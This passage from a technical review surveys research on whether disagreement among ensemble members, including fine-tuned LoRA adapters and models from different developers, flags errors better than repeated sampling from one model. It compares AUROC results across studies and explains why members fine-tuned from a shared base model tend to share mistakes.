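An ensemble usually makes better predictions than its individual members, but a larger model also usually makes better predictions than a smaller one. In a 2021 talk, *Uncertainty Modeling from 50M to 1B*, Tran argued that researchers often ignore the effect of size when they compare an ensemble with one of its own members. If they compared ten models with one model ten times as large, the ensemble's advantage would shrink a great deal or disappear.

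Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this objection on image classifiers. They began with the usual explanation for the success of ensembles, that the members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as 1 − Σ p², where the sum runs over all the classes. This quantity splits exactly into two parts:

ensemble uncertainty = variance between members + average uncertainty of the members

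If two members predict probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each member's uncertainty is 0.18. Their averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which has an uncertainty of 0.50. The variance between them is the difference, 0.32.

Abe and colleagues trained ten ensembles on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and three on ImageNet, with five networks in each ensemble. The variance between the members' predictions was higher on unfamiliar images, but the members were also individually less certain about those images. When the researchers compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, the variance was almost identical. The remaining differences were a few percentage points at most or were not statistically significant. Disagreement rose on the unfamiliar images only because the individual networks were less certain, which a single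 network could also have shown.

Like the measure that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prefer, the variance equals the improvement from averaging the members' predictions, whichever class is correct. For the variance, this improvement is in the Brier score, the squared distance between a prediction and the correct answer, so lower is better. In the example above, the members' scores average 0.82 and their averaged prediction scores 0.50, a difference of 0.32.

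Abe and colleagues then asked whether a larger network improves on the same images as an ensemble does. They compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network that had the same average Brier score, 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. The ensemble's improvements over a single small network correlated with the wider network's at 0.81 across the familiar images and 0.76 across the new ones. So the images on which small networks disagree are largely the ones a bigger network would handle better. They found no reason, apart from practical ones, to prefer an ensemble to a suitably chosen single model.

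*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), a study of disagreement between compressed copies of one language model, still cites this objection as a caution about deep ensembles. Because of this objection, a firm should compare five fine-tuned models with a single fine-tuned model that costs as much to run as all five, as well as with one of the five.

This result may not carry over fully to text. All the unfamiliar images in these tests showed the same classes as the training images, but came from new collections or had added blur or fog. For a system trained to translate from English, a German sentence is much further from the training data.

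The copying results also break the pattern in Abe and colleagues' images, where greater confidence came with less disagreement. On German input to the English–German system, total uncertainty from all tokens had an AUROC of 0.408, while mutual information had 0.761. Total uncertainty is the sum of mutual information and the members' average entropy, so if the total tended to be lower on German and disagreement tended to be higher, the members must have been more confident on German than on English. Disagreement therefore helped detect the German input when the members' own uncertainty did not. Malinin and Gales did not test a larger translation model, which might copy less.

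Abe and colleagues showed that exact Bayesian inference, which weighs every possible model by how well it explains the data, produces more disagreement on unfamiliar inputs, even after accounting for noise. This also supports a narrower reading of their result. Comparing plausible models is therefore sound, but a handful of networks with different random seeds may represent those models poorly.

One response is to make the ensemble members more different from each other. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) suggests that several distinct, smaller pretrained models may be better for estimating uncertainty than one large one. Its argument is about language models that share a pretrained base, whereas each network in Abe and colleagues' main experiments started from its own random weights. But variety alone may not be enough. Abe and colleagues also combined image classifiers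 with different architectures, and these mixed ensembles were no more accurate on unfamiliar images than would be expected from their accuracy on familiar ones.

Ensembles can also be more practical. Abe and colleagues accept that training one model to match an ensemble is not always straightforward, whereas training the same model again with another seed is simple. A firm that already uses the largest base model it can run also can't switch to a larger one.

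### What tests on fine-tuned models add

Xie and colleagues found that fine-tuning on examples made a model's confidence more reliable on familiar tasks, which gives disagreement a stronger baseline to beat. Ensemble members that start from the same base model are also likely to differ less from one another. The translation results could therefore overstate how well an ensemble of fine-tuned models would perform.

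Wang and colleagues trained such an ensemble, made up of five LoRA adapters on Meta's open model LLaMA 13B, for each of six sets of multiple-choice questions. A single adapter was more accurate than the base model prompted with a few worked examples, but it was overconfident when wrong. Averaging the five adapters' predictions usually improved both accuracy and calibration.

They also tested the models on unfamiliar questions, for example by training adapters on everyday common sense and testing them on academic subjects. They treated a low probability for the most likely option as a sign that a question was unfamiliar. For an ensemble, this probability measures total uncertainty, so the experiment supports averaging fine-tuned models but does not show whether disagreement adds anything to the average. Each answer was a single letter, so the problems of length and wording did not arise.

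Generating database queries is closer to the firm's needs, because the output is long and a small mistake can change the answer. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) studied models that turn questions into SQL, the standard database query language. It examined how well the models' confidence identified errors when the database was new, the query structures were new or the inputs themselves shifted. The paper found no clear earlier research on withholding doubtful queries under such changes.

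Suppose the firm trains its models to count inspections and an employee asks for the average cost per inspection in each year. The words and the database are familiar, but the question needs a query with a new structure. A signal that detects unfamiliar vocabulary could miss this, so testing an ensemble on foreign sentences would not be enough to show that it detects questions like this one.

Some alternatives to disagreement need only one generating model. *AP-OOD* (2026) detects unfamiliar inputs from token embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses internally to represent each token. It learns to combine information from individual tokens into a score for the whole text, and it improved detection for summarisation and translation. The paper gives the example of a news summariser that receives a cooking recipe. Such a detector could replace an ensemble if the firm only wants to know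 whether an input is unusual. It would help less with the faint scan, where the input is familiar but the answer is doubtful.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* studies how to use agreement between models to estimate accuracy over a whole unfamiliar dataset without knowing any of the correct answers. If the firm took over another company's records, such an estimate could help it decide whether to use the model on them, but not which answers to withhold. According to the paper, brief fine-tuning from heavily trained weights may leave the models too similar for the method to work.

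Deliberately misleading inputs are a harder test than unusual ones. Malinin and Gales tested shuffled and foreign-language sentences, which were unfamiliar but not designed to produce a particular wrong answer. An employee might ask, "Why did the bridge close in 1940?" when the bridge never closed. The wording resembles the training data, and every ensemble member may accept the false premise and give the same plausible reason. High AUROCs on shuffled text are weak evidence that disagreement would catch that answer.

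## Does disagreement add anything to repeated sampling?

Disagreement between models can catch errors that repeated sampling misses, even if it ranks answers less accurately on its own. A good test therefore evaluates each signal separately and then both together.

Two studies from 2026 had different results. Taparia and colleagues fine-tuned five adapters from one base model and found that disagreement between them was no better than guessing at identifying unreliable answers to trivia questions. Hamidieh and colleagues used five models from different developers and found that adding disagreement to sampling improved the average AUROC on all ten tasks.

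### Five adapters from one base model

Taparia and colleagues trained five LoRA adapters for Llama 3 8B and five for Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions (TriviaQA), then did the same with school maths problems (GSM8K). Within each group of five, only the random seed differed. Each adapter wrote one greedy answer, and the score was the semantic entropy of the five answers. For comparison, the researchers drew five samples from one model at temperature 0.7. They also had another model reword each question in five ways and collected a greedy answer to each version. These are the AUROCs:

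| Questions | Model | Five adapters | Five samples | Five rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.499 | 0.731 | 0.705 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 27B | 0.498 | 0.636 | 0.761 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 0.598 | 0.533 | 0.518 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 27B | 0.500 | 0.383 | 0.334 |

On trivia, the adapters gave no useful warning, while sampling and rewording both did. On maths, the adapters scored higher than sampling, but this is weak evidence in their favour because Gemma's adapters only matched guessing and its samples did worse. The expected calibration error was also above 0.8 for every maths score, which suggests a problem with how the experiment grouped or marked worked solutions.

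The test of correctness was loose. According to the main text, an answer counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score was at least 0.3. ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer in the same order. The wrong answer "12 May 1941" scores 0.67 against the reference "12 May 1932" and passes, while the right answer "The bridge opened to the public in 1932" scores only 0.22 against the reference "1932" and fails. The appendix describes a different test, in which the answer and the reference must imply each other. But marking errors add noise to the results of all three methods, so they do not easily explain why only the adapters failed on trivia.

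The adapters may have barely differed from one another. Taparia and colleagues did not report how often the adapters gave different answers, but the training settings make small differences plausible. Each adapter had rank 8 and changed only two of the weight matrices in each attention layer. Taparia and colleagues trained the adapters for one pass through the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, which is low for LoRA. Wang and colleagues found that stopping training early keeps adapters close to the pretrained model.

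The trivia scores fit this explanation. If all five adapters gave the same answer to almost every question, almost every entropy would be 0, and tied scores produce an AUROC of 0.5. Both AUROCs were within 0.002 of 0.5. However, scores that varied without any relation to the errors would also produce an AUROC near 0.5.

Greedy decoding may have hidden some differences, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since the rewordings also used greedy decoding and worked well on trivia.

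Taparia and colleagues probably sampled from the models as released, because they also tested sampling on four smaller Gemma models for which they trained no adapters. If so, the comparison does not separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of using several models.

They also did not test the adapters in combination with sampling. When the samples and rewordings both indicated low uncertainty, 17 per cent of the trivia answers were still wrong. Adapters that flagged some of those errors could be useful despite a poor overall AUROC.

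### Five models from different developers

Hamidieh and colleagues used instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. They did not fine-tune these models further, so their results do not show how well an ensemble of fine-tuned models would work.

Each model in turn served as the reference model, the one whose uncertainty was estimated. The sampling score measures how much ten of the reference model's answers vary. The disagreement score measures how much more its answers differ from the group's than from each other. The combined score includes both.

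For the disagreement and combined scores, each of the five models wrote two answers, so every method used ten answers in total. The researchers measured dissimilarity by comparing embeddings of whole answers. Llama 3 70B judged whether the answers were correct. These AUROCs are averages over the five reference models:

| Task | Sampling | Disagreement alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
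| CoQA (conversations about a passage) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WMT16 (German-to-English translation) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| NQ-open (questions typed into Google) | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| AmbigQA (questions that may be ambiguous) | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| QASPER (questions about scientific papers) | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

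The tenth task was writing one-sentence news summaries. Across all ten tasks, the combined score beat sampling in 42 of the 50 pairings of model and task. The largest average gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 on WMT16.

The HotpotQA gain is the most reliable of these. Each task had only 100 prompts, and each AUROC on CoQA and WMT16 depends on only three to nine wrong answers. On HotpotQA, every model gave at least 29 wrong answers.

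The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest, because in both, disagreement alone did worse than sampling on trivia. The adapters' score contained no sampling variation, so its closest equivalent in the table is disagreement alone, which scored 0.60 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.77 for sampling. Hamidieh and colleagues got their improvement on trivia by combining disagreement with sampling.

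Taking more samples from one model did not close the gap in a separate test on TriviaQA. Going from five samples to twenty raised the average AUROC from 0.74 to 0.77, but one answer from each of the five models gave 0.89. This advantage is much larger than the 0.04 in the main results for the same dataset, and Hamidieh and colleagues do not explain the difference.

They also compared the combined score with 15 single-model scores, using Mistral 7B as the reference model. Over eight tasks, the combined score averaged 0.72 and the best single-model score 0.64. But on four of the tasks, at least one single-model score beat the combined score. The largest difference was on GSM8K, where SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer against other samples from the same model, scored 0.77 and the combined score 0.61. Choosing the best of 15 methods after seeing the results favors the single-model methods,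 but a firm with its own test questions could make a similar choice.

The method also helped with two larger commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though 0.58 is still not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Where disagreement helps

Hamidieh and colleagues pooled all their tasks and divided the answers into three equal groups by sampling uncertainty. In the group with the least uncertainty, disagreement was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. This difference was still clear among the 5 per cent of answers on which the reference model was most consistent, but it shrank as sampling uncertainty rose. The overall pattern was similar for individual models and tasks.

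One would expect this if disagreement between models catches confident errors, which repeated sampling cannot tell from right answers. A firm that queries other models only when samples from its own model disagree would miss these errors.

A simple calculation shows why accuracy matters too. Suppose a second model is right with probability *a*, whether or not the first model is right, and that two wrong answers match with probability *s*. If each question has one right answer, the chance that the models disagree is

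1 − a, if the first model is right

1 − (1 − a) × s, if the first model is wrong

Disagreement works best when models usually agree on the right answer and rarely give the same wrong one. If *a* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.2, the models disagree on 10 per cent of the first model's right answers and 98 per cent of its wrong ones, for an AUROC of 0.94. If *a* is 0.3 and *s* is still 0.2, the figures are 70 and 86 per cent, and the AUROC falls to 0.58.

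The experiments showed the same pattern. Hamidieh and colleagues measured how much the models' sets of correctly answered questions overlapped on each task. Disagreement separated right from wrong answers better on tasks with more overlap (a correlation of 0.72). They also calculated how much accuracy would improve from always picking the model that knew the answer. Disagreement performed worse on tasks where this improvement was larger (a correlation of −0.72). When models know different things, a model that answers correctly often disagrees with others that are wrong.

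Questions with several right answers cause a similar problem. If every model names each of the bridge's five engineers equally often, a model's answers differ from each other as much as they differ from the other models' answers, so the disagreement is 0. If each model instead always gives the same name, but the name differs between models, the disagreement is high even though every answer is correct.

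Many different sentences can summarise a news article well. On news summaries, the combined score helped some of the weaker models, raising Mistral's AUROC from 0.482 to 0.725. Qwen was the most accurate model on this task, and its AUROC fell slightly, from 0.819 to 0.811. Hamidieh and colleagues also attribute the small gains on TruthfulQA to its variety of valid answers. Misconceptions shared by the models could be another cause, since they make wrong answers more likely to match.

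Disagreement can be hard to interpret when there is no single correct answer. Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, asked sixteen models to interpret fifteen fictional psychotherapy cases. They calculated an effective number of different interpretations, counting near-identical texts as one. The average was 1.69 for the sixteen models together and 1.43 for repeated runs of a single model. The amount of disagreement depended on the clinical subject, not on how open to interpretation the case was meant to be. On a task like this, a firm could not treat disagreement as a sign of error or even of ambiguity.

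### What withholding answers would gain

A higher AUROC does not show how many more of the released answers would be right. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore measured accuracy after withholding the most uncertain fifth of the answers. These are the results for six of their tasks:

| Task | Sampling | Disagreement alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 66.2% | 67.2% | 69.2% |
| CoQA | 96.5% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
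| TriviaQA | 69.0% | 61.8% | 70.2% |
| NQ-open | 57.2% | 52.8% | 57.5% |
| GSM8K | 54.8% | 54.0% | 54.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 75.0% | 75.0% | 73.0% |

The models answered an average of 58 per cent of the TriviaQA questions correctly before withholding any answers. Withholding the fifth of answers with the highest sampling uncertainty raised accuracy to 69.0 per cent, while using disagreement alone to choose which fifth to withhold raised it only to 61.8 per cent. The combined score raised accuracy 1.2 percentage points more than sampling alone. Its largest advantage over sampling when withholding a fifth of answers was three points, on HotpotQA.

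Hamidieh and colleagues also averaged the error rate over every possible share of answers withheld. By this measure, disagreement alone did worse than sampling on seven of the ten tasks, and the combined score did best on all ten.

Disagreement alone does badly partly because it misses uncertainty that all the models share, as with the faint scan that could read 1932 or 1934. Repeated sampling would flag the question about that scan. A firm should therefore use disagreement in addition to sampling, not instead of it.

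### How much of the gain needs different pretraining?

Hamidieh and colleagues' most relevant test for an ensemble of fine-tuned models is in their paper's appendix. They replaced the models from other developers with altered copies of the reference model. They kept the strongest components of each copy's weight matrices and added random noise to the rest. The combined score still beat sampling in some cases, but the improvement was smaller overall than with models from different developers.

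Some of the gain is therefore possible without different pretraining, but the paper shows this comparison only in a graph, so the share is hard to estimate. Random noise is also a poor substitute for fine-tuning. Adapters trained with different seeds learn from task data, which could make their differences more relevant to the task or make their answers more alike. Models from different developers differ in instruction tuning as well as pretraining, so the larger gain may not come from pretraining alone.

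The gain may also have come from comparing models with more accurate ones. A stronger model is more likely to be right, so disagreement with it is better evidence of an error. On TriviaQA, NQ-open and AmbigQA, the largest improvement was for Qwen, the least accurate of the five models on all three. Llama was the most accurate on AmbigQA and GSM8K, and adding disagreement lowered its AUROC on both. But accuracy can't explain all of the gain, because on TriviaQA the combined score also beat sampling for Qwen 2.5 32B, which is much stronger than the smaller models it was compared with.

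Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a cheaper version of the same idea. A second model wrote one greedy answer, and the score was whether it matched the first model's. They compared this with semantic entropy from ten samples of the first model:

| Task | One answer from a second model | Ten samples from the first |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 0.756 | 0.611 |
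| TriviaQA with a passage to read | 0.782 | 0.747 |
| TriviaQA without a passage | 0.789 | 0.804 |
| GSM8K | 0.898 | 0.728 |

These averages cover only pairs in which the second model was more accurate by over 5 percentage points. In one GSM8K pair, the first model got 37 per cent of the problems right and the second got 90 per cent. Their disagreement had an AUROC of 0.985, mostly because the second model was usually right.

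The seven pairs of models whose accuracy differed by less than 10 points give a fairer comparison. The second model's answer was the better signal in four pairs and ten samples were better in three. The average AUROC was 0.80 for the second model's answer and 0.77 for ten samples. So one answer from a comparable model was about as good a signal as ten samples, though seven pairs are too few to show which is better.

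Both GSM8K pairs in this group had an AUROC above 0.8, while Hamidieh and colleagues' combined score averaged only 0.65 on the same kind of problem. Gorbett and Jana compared only the final numbers, whereas Hamidieh and colleagues compared whole solutions, so two correct solutions with different working could look like disagreement. That may explain part of their weak result on maths, where each problem does have a single right answer.

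Gorbett and Jana also had the second model score the first model's answer without writing its own. On TriviaQA with a passage, Qwen 7B's perplexity on Mistral 7B's answers had an AUROC of only 0.42, while Mistral's own token entropy had an AUROC of 0.85. Qwen's perplexity did poorly even though the two models come from different developers and were almost equally accurate. Gorbett and Jana suggest that this kind of check fails when both models lack the same knowledge.

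### A larger test at equal cost

*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (Till, Smeaton and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of models with single models, using about 40 answers per question in each case. Each team divided the answers equally among its members. The team's final answer was the most common one, and its uncertainty was the semantic entropy of all the answers. The researchers drew teams from 15 models and tested them on 11 sets of questions about maths, science and general knowledge.

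The detailed analysis covered 586 teams whose members were strong and similar in ability. On average, a team's AUROC was 1.84 per cent higher than its best member's and 5.63 per cent higher than its median member's. These are relative changes, so if the best member had an AUROC of 0.80, the team's would be about 0.815. The team beat its best member in 92 per cent of cases. The firm would not usually know in advance which member was best, so the larger gain over the median may be closer to the gain it would get.

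Teams improved less reliably when their members were evenly matched but not necessarily strong. Only 68 per cent of those teams had a higher AUROC than their best member, because weaker models more often contradict a right answer. Till and colleagues suggest that strong models benefit more because they repeat their errors more consistently, so disagreement with other models can reveal more errors that repeated sampling misses.

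The gains cannot be attributed to disagreement alone, because a team's majority vote can produce different answers from a single model's. The AUROCs for teams and single models are therefore computed on different sets of right and wrong answers. The 586 teams are also far from independent tests, because they share 15 models.

None of these studies compares a same-base ensemble, a cross-family ensemble and repeated sampling on the same questions with equal compute. Taparia and colleagues tested no models from other developers, while Till and colleagues tested no ensemble fine-tuned from one base. Hamidieh and colleagues came closest to this comparison with their noisy copies. The evidence that disagreement adds to repeated sampling therefore comes almost entirely from models with different pretraining, rather than from several fine-tuned versions of one base model.

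### Errors that cross company lines

Even models from different developers share some confident errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed repeated answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. For 77 per cent of the results from GPT-4.1, at least 80 per cent of the samples chose the same option. The majority answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those cases.

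Ding then compared GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 of the questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, or 67 per cent. Given how often each model chose each wrong option, they would match by chance about 31 per cent of the time. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar. Claude Opus 4.7 matched GPT-4.1 on 6 of 12 shared errors, too few to rule out chance.

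In the earlier formula, if the second model is right half the time, raising *s* from 0.31 to 0.67 lowers the AUROC of disagreement from 0.67 to 0.58. The drop may be smaller for free-text answers, because a multiple-choice question has only three wrong options. A few questions may also have faulty answer keys, which would make a shared right answer look like a shared error.

Disagreement would still have caught many of GPT-4.1's errors. If GPT-4.1 was wrong on about half of the 46 questions, as it was on the full set, Haiku gave a different answer on more than half of the questions GPT-4.1 got wrong.

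## Why do models fine-tuned from one base share mistakes?

An ensemble can expose a confident error only if at least one member gives a different answer. Members fine-tuned from one base often give the same wrong answer, which may be why disagreement among LoRA adapters was near chance at detecting errors on trivia questions. Every member starts with the base model's parameters, and fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. The training examples correct some of the base's errors, but errors they do not address can remain in every member.

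### How an error survives fine-tuning

Suppose the firm's records don't give the year the bridge opened. The base model assigns 1932 a logit 3 higher than 1941, which makes 1932 about 20 times as likely. Fine-tuning on letters and accounts still shifts this gap a little, by a different random amount in each member. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance that any one member ends up ranking 1941 above 1932 is about one in a billion, so all five members will answer 1932.

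If the gap is only 0.3, the base gives 1932 a probability of 0.57 and 1941 a probability of 0.43. The same random shifts now reverse the order in 27 per cent of members, and about 80 per cent of the time, five members will not all give the same answer. But a likelihood of 0.57 is already a reason to doubt the answer. Small random changes reverse the order only when the two probabilities are close, so disagreement between such members mostly repeats information already available from one model's likelihood.

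More generally, member *m*'s error in the gap is b + s_m, where b is the same for every member and s_m differs between them. The spread of the members depends only on the s_m. Adding members averages out the s_m but leaves b unchanged.

Fine-tuning can also add shared errors. If an inspection report misprints the year, all five members may learn the misprint, whether or not they share a base.

### Early evidence from reward models

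Gleave and Irving tested a same-base ensemble in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. A reward model takes a text and outputs one number, which predicts how much people will like it. The difference between the rewards of two texts gives the probability that a person prefers the first. They measured disagreement as the variance of that probability across the ensemble's members, which avoided the problems of comparing long outputs. This also makes the experiment less like the firm's case, in which the members write text.

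The ensemble members were copies of a small DeepMind language model, in sizes from 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Gleave and Irving gave each copy a new final layer with random weights, then fine-tuned the whole network on people's choices between pairs of summaries. To vary the data between members, they randomly counted each comparison either twice or not at all, with equal probability, separately for each member.

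They first used disagreement to choose which 4,096 comparisons to train on, since the examples the members disagree on should be the most informative. The resulting models were not significantly more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

That could have happened because the comparisons were all about equally informative, so Gleave and Irving also measured error directly. They trained one model on all the human choices and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from that model and measured how far each ensemble's probabilities were from the model's. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42. Resampling the data raised the correlation slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

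Part of the weakness comes from the small ensembles, because three members give only a rough estimate of the spread. Gleave and Irving suggest that thousands of members might be enough. But if shared errors are the main problem, adding members should stop raising the correlation well before it reaches 1. Gleave and Irving suspect that the common base made the members too similar, but they did not test members with different bases, so their experiment cannot separate this cause from others.

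### How much of the error can disagreement reveal?

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much of a model's error its disagreement with similar models reveals. They worked with next-token prediction on web pages from August 2026, recent enough that few of the models could have trained on them. Some loss is unavoidable, since nobody can predict every word of a text. The rest is reducible, and it splits into two parts:

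members' average loss − unavoidable loss = (members' average loss − pooled loss) + (pooled loss − unavoidable loss)

The first bracket is the visible part, which equals the members' disagreement when geometric pooling combines their predictions. The second is the invisible part, which remains after pooling and includes every error the members share. Suppose the members' average loss is 0.50, the pooled loss is 0.47 and the unavoidable loss is 0.32. The reducible loss is then 0.18, of which 0.03, or 17 per cent, is visible.

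As models grow, the visible part shrinks roughly as N^−γ and the invisible part roughly as N^−α, where N is the number of parameters. The last column below extends the fitted curves to a trillion parameters, far beyond most of the models tested.

| Models compared | γ (visible) | α (invisible) | Projected visible share at a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.200 | 0.285 | 19% |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.162 | 0.240 | 17% |
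| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.152 | 0.256 | 19% |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3 | 0.118 | 0.276 | 33% |
| Small models that predict single bytes | 0.082 | 0.170 | 13% |

For the Qwen pairs, a tenfold increase in size cuts the visible part of the error by 24 per cent and the invisible part by 47 per cent. The visible share therefore grows with size, which favours ensembles of large models. But even at a trillion parameters, at least two thirds of the reducible error is projected to remain invisible. These models did not share a pretrained base. Most groups consist of models trained from scratch with different seeds, and the Qwen pairs come from two generations with different training data.

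The shares depend on the unavoidable loss, which nobody knows. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate it at 0.317 nats per byte, slightly below 0.334, the lowest loss of any tested model. Across the values they consider plausible, the projected shares range from 10 to 42 per cent. If the unavoidable loss were zero, the visible share would be smaller for larger public models, but that would require text to be perfectly predictable.

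A large visible share would be of little use to the firm if disagreement were high in the wrong places. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore tested whether it predicts the error at individual positions in a text. They used a larger model's predictions as a stand-in for the truth and measured the members' average divergence from them. These are the shares of the variation in error that each score explained, for the largest models tested in each family:

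| Models | Disagreement | One model's entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| DataDecide | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Qwen | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Delphi | 0.35 | 0.12 |

Disagreement between separately pretrained models tracked error better than a single-model signal did. But for the small byte-level models, entropy was the better predictor at every size. The figures for Qwen and Delphi may be too favourable, because a larger model from the same family stood in for the truth. Any mistake it shared with the models being compared would have counted as correct.

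### What members lose by sharing their training

To see how a shared training history reduces disagreement, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained byte-level models with up to about 170 million parameters. They copied each model partway through training, then trained all the parameters of the original and the copy on the same remaining data in different orders. They compared the disagreement between original and copy with the disagreement between two models that had different starting weights and saw the data in different orders throughout.

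| Share of training in common | Disagreement left, across six model sizes |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90–104% |
| 2.5% | 83–97% |
| 12.5% | 66–72% |
| 62.5% | 25–38% |

If f is the fraction of training in common, the results roughly follow the formula

share of disagreement lost = 0.857 × f^0.445

On a second set of texts the exponent was 0.467, so the lost disagreement grows approximately with the square root of f. Sharing even the first eighth of training removes about a third of the disagreement, and sharing half removes 63 per cent.

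The more training a copy shared with the original model, the more similar their final weights were. The correlation between the weights was 0.94 to 0.97 when the two models shared 62.5 per cent of training, and 0.37 to 0.58 when they shared only 0.5 per cent.

Fine-tuning lies far outside the range of this experiment. If a base model trains on ten trillion tokens and fine-tuning adds ten million, the members share 99.9999 per cent of their training. The formula predicts that they would keep 14 per cent of the disagreement, but it predicts the same for models that share all their training, which are identical and cannot disagree. The formula also comes from models that continued training on the same kind of text, whereas fine-tuning introduces a new task, which could push members further apart. The formula supports the expectation that same-base members will disagree much less, but it does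 not give a reliable figure.

A test with LoRA adapters is closer to the firm's situation. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze their models after 62.5 per cent of training and trained two adapters on the remaining data, with different seeds and data orders. The resulting models disagreed only 9 to 18 per cent as much as independently trained models did, and less than half as much as models whose parameters could all change in the remaining training.

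Raising the adapters' rank did not reliably help. In the largest model, the share rose from 10 per cent at rank 8 to 18 per cent at rank 384, but in the smallest it fell from 11 to 9 per cent. At every size and rank, the pooled prediction of two adapters had a higher loss than one model that continued training in full, so the adapters agreed more without being more accurate.

If disagreement between independently trained models reveals about a fifth of their reducible error, and adapters keep 9 to 18 per cent of that disagreement, then disagreement between adapters would reveal only about 2 to 4 per cent of theirs. This rough estimate combines results from very different models, and the adapters continued general training instead of learning a task, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful.

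### Do models from different developers make different mistakes?

An ensemble of models from different families might avoid mistakes that come from a common base. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how far this helps by comparing hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

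| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Even unrelated models can be expected to share more mistakes than random choice would produce, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Models often shared mistakes, and those with a common origin did so more often. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, after adjusting for accuracy and other features, the rate of shared mistakes was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. On HELM, the increase for models from the same company was only 2.2 points.

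Accuracy mattered more on HELM. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average chose the same wrong option about 13.5 points more often than two average models. This may be because strong models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are mostly on misleading questions or questions with faulty answer keys. Choosing better models from different companies does not ensure that their errors will differ.

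Two pairs of models on HELM show that it can be hard to judge independence from names. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which also accepts images, chose the same option on 97 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, which fits with Meta having built one on the other. A Google model and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87 per cent of theirs, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A firm that combines models from different families should therefore measure how often they share errors before relying on them.

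The matching rate leaves out how often two models fail on the same question, which also affects how many errors disagreement exposes. If the second model is right on half of the first model's errors and gives the same wrong answer on 40 per cent of the rest, disagreement exposes 80 per cent of the errors. If a second model fine-tuned from the same base is right on only 10 per cent and gives the same wrong answer on 90 per cent of the rest, disagreement exposes only 19 per cent. A model from a different developer can help by correctly answering some questions that the first model gets wrong and by making different mistakes on others.

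Shared errors can also distort how an ensemble is tested. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, they overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the grader, because shared wrong answers counted as correct. A firm that grades its ensemble's answers with a related model will miss some of the errors the models share.

### Changing the output layer, the order or the data

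A firm with only one base model can still vary how it fine-tunes each member. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* compared three ways to do this: a new output layer with random weights, a different order of training examples, and a different subset of them.

The test relied on a consequence of shared errors. Accuracy usually falls on unfamiliar data. If the members make different mistakes, their agreement falls too, and the paper's method of estimating accuracy relies on that fall. If they make the same mistakes, agreement stays high and the estimate is too optimistic. These are the average errors in the estimates, as percentages of the true performance:

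| Task and unfamiliar data | New random weights | Data order | Data subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the answer in a passage, Amazon reviews | 6.3 | 10.3 | 16.2 |
| Marking the answer in a passage, Reddit posts | 3.5 | 9.6 | 13.9 |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 11.7 | 15.4 | 15.5 |
| Writing the answer, Amazon reviews | 13.9 | 12.1 | 16.4 |
| Writing the answer, Reddit posts | 6.6 | 6.6 | 10.1 |

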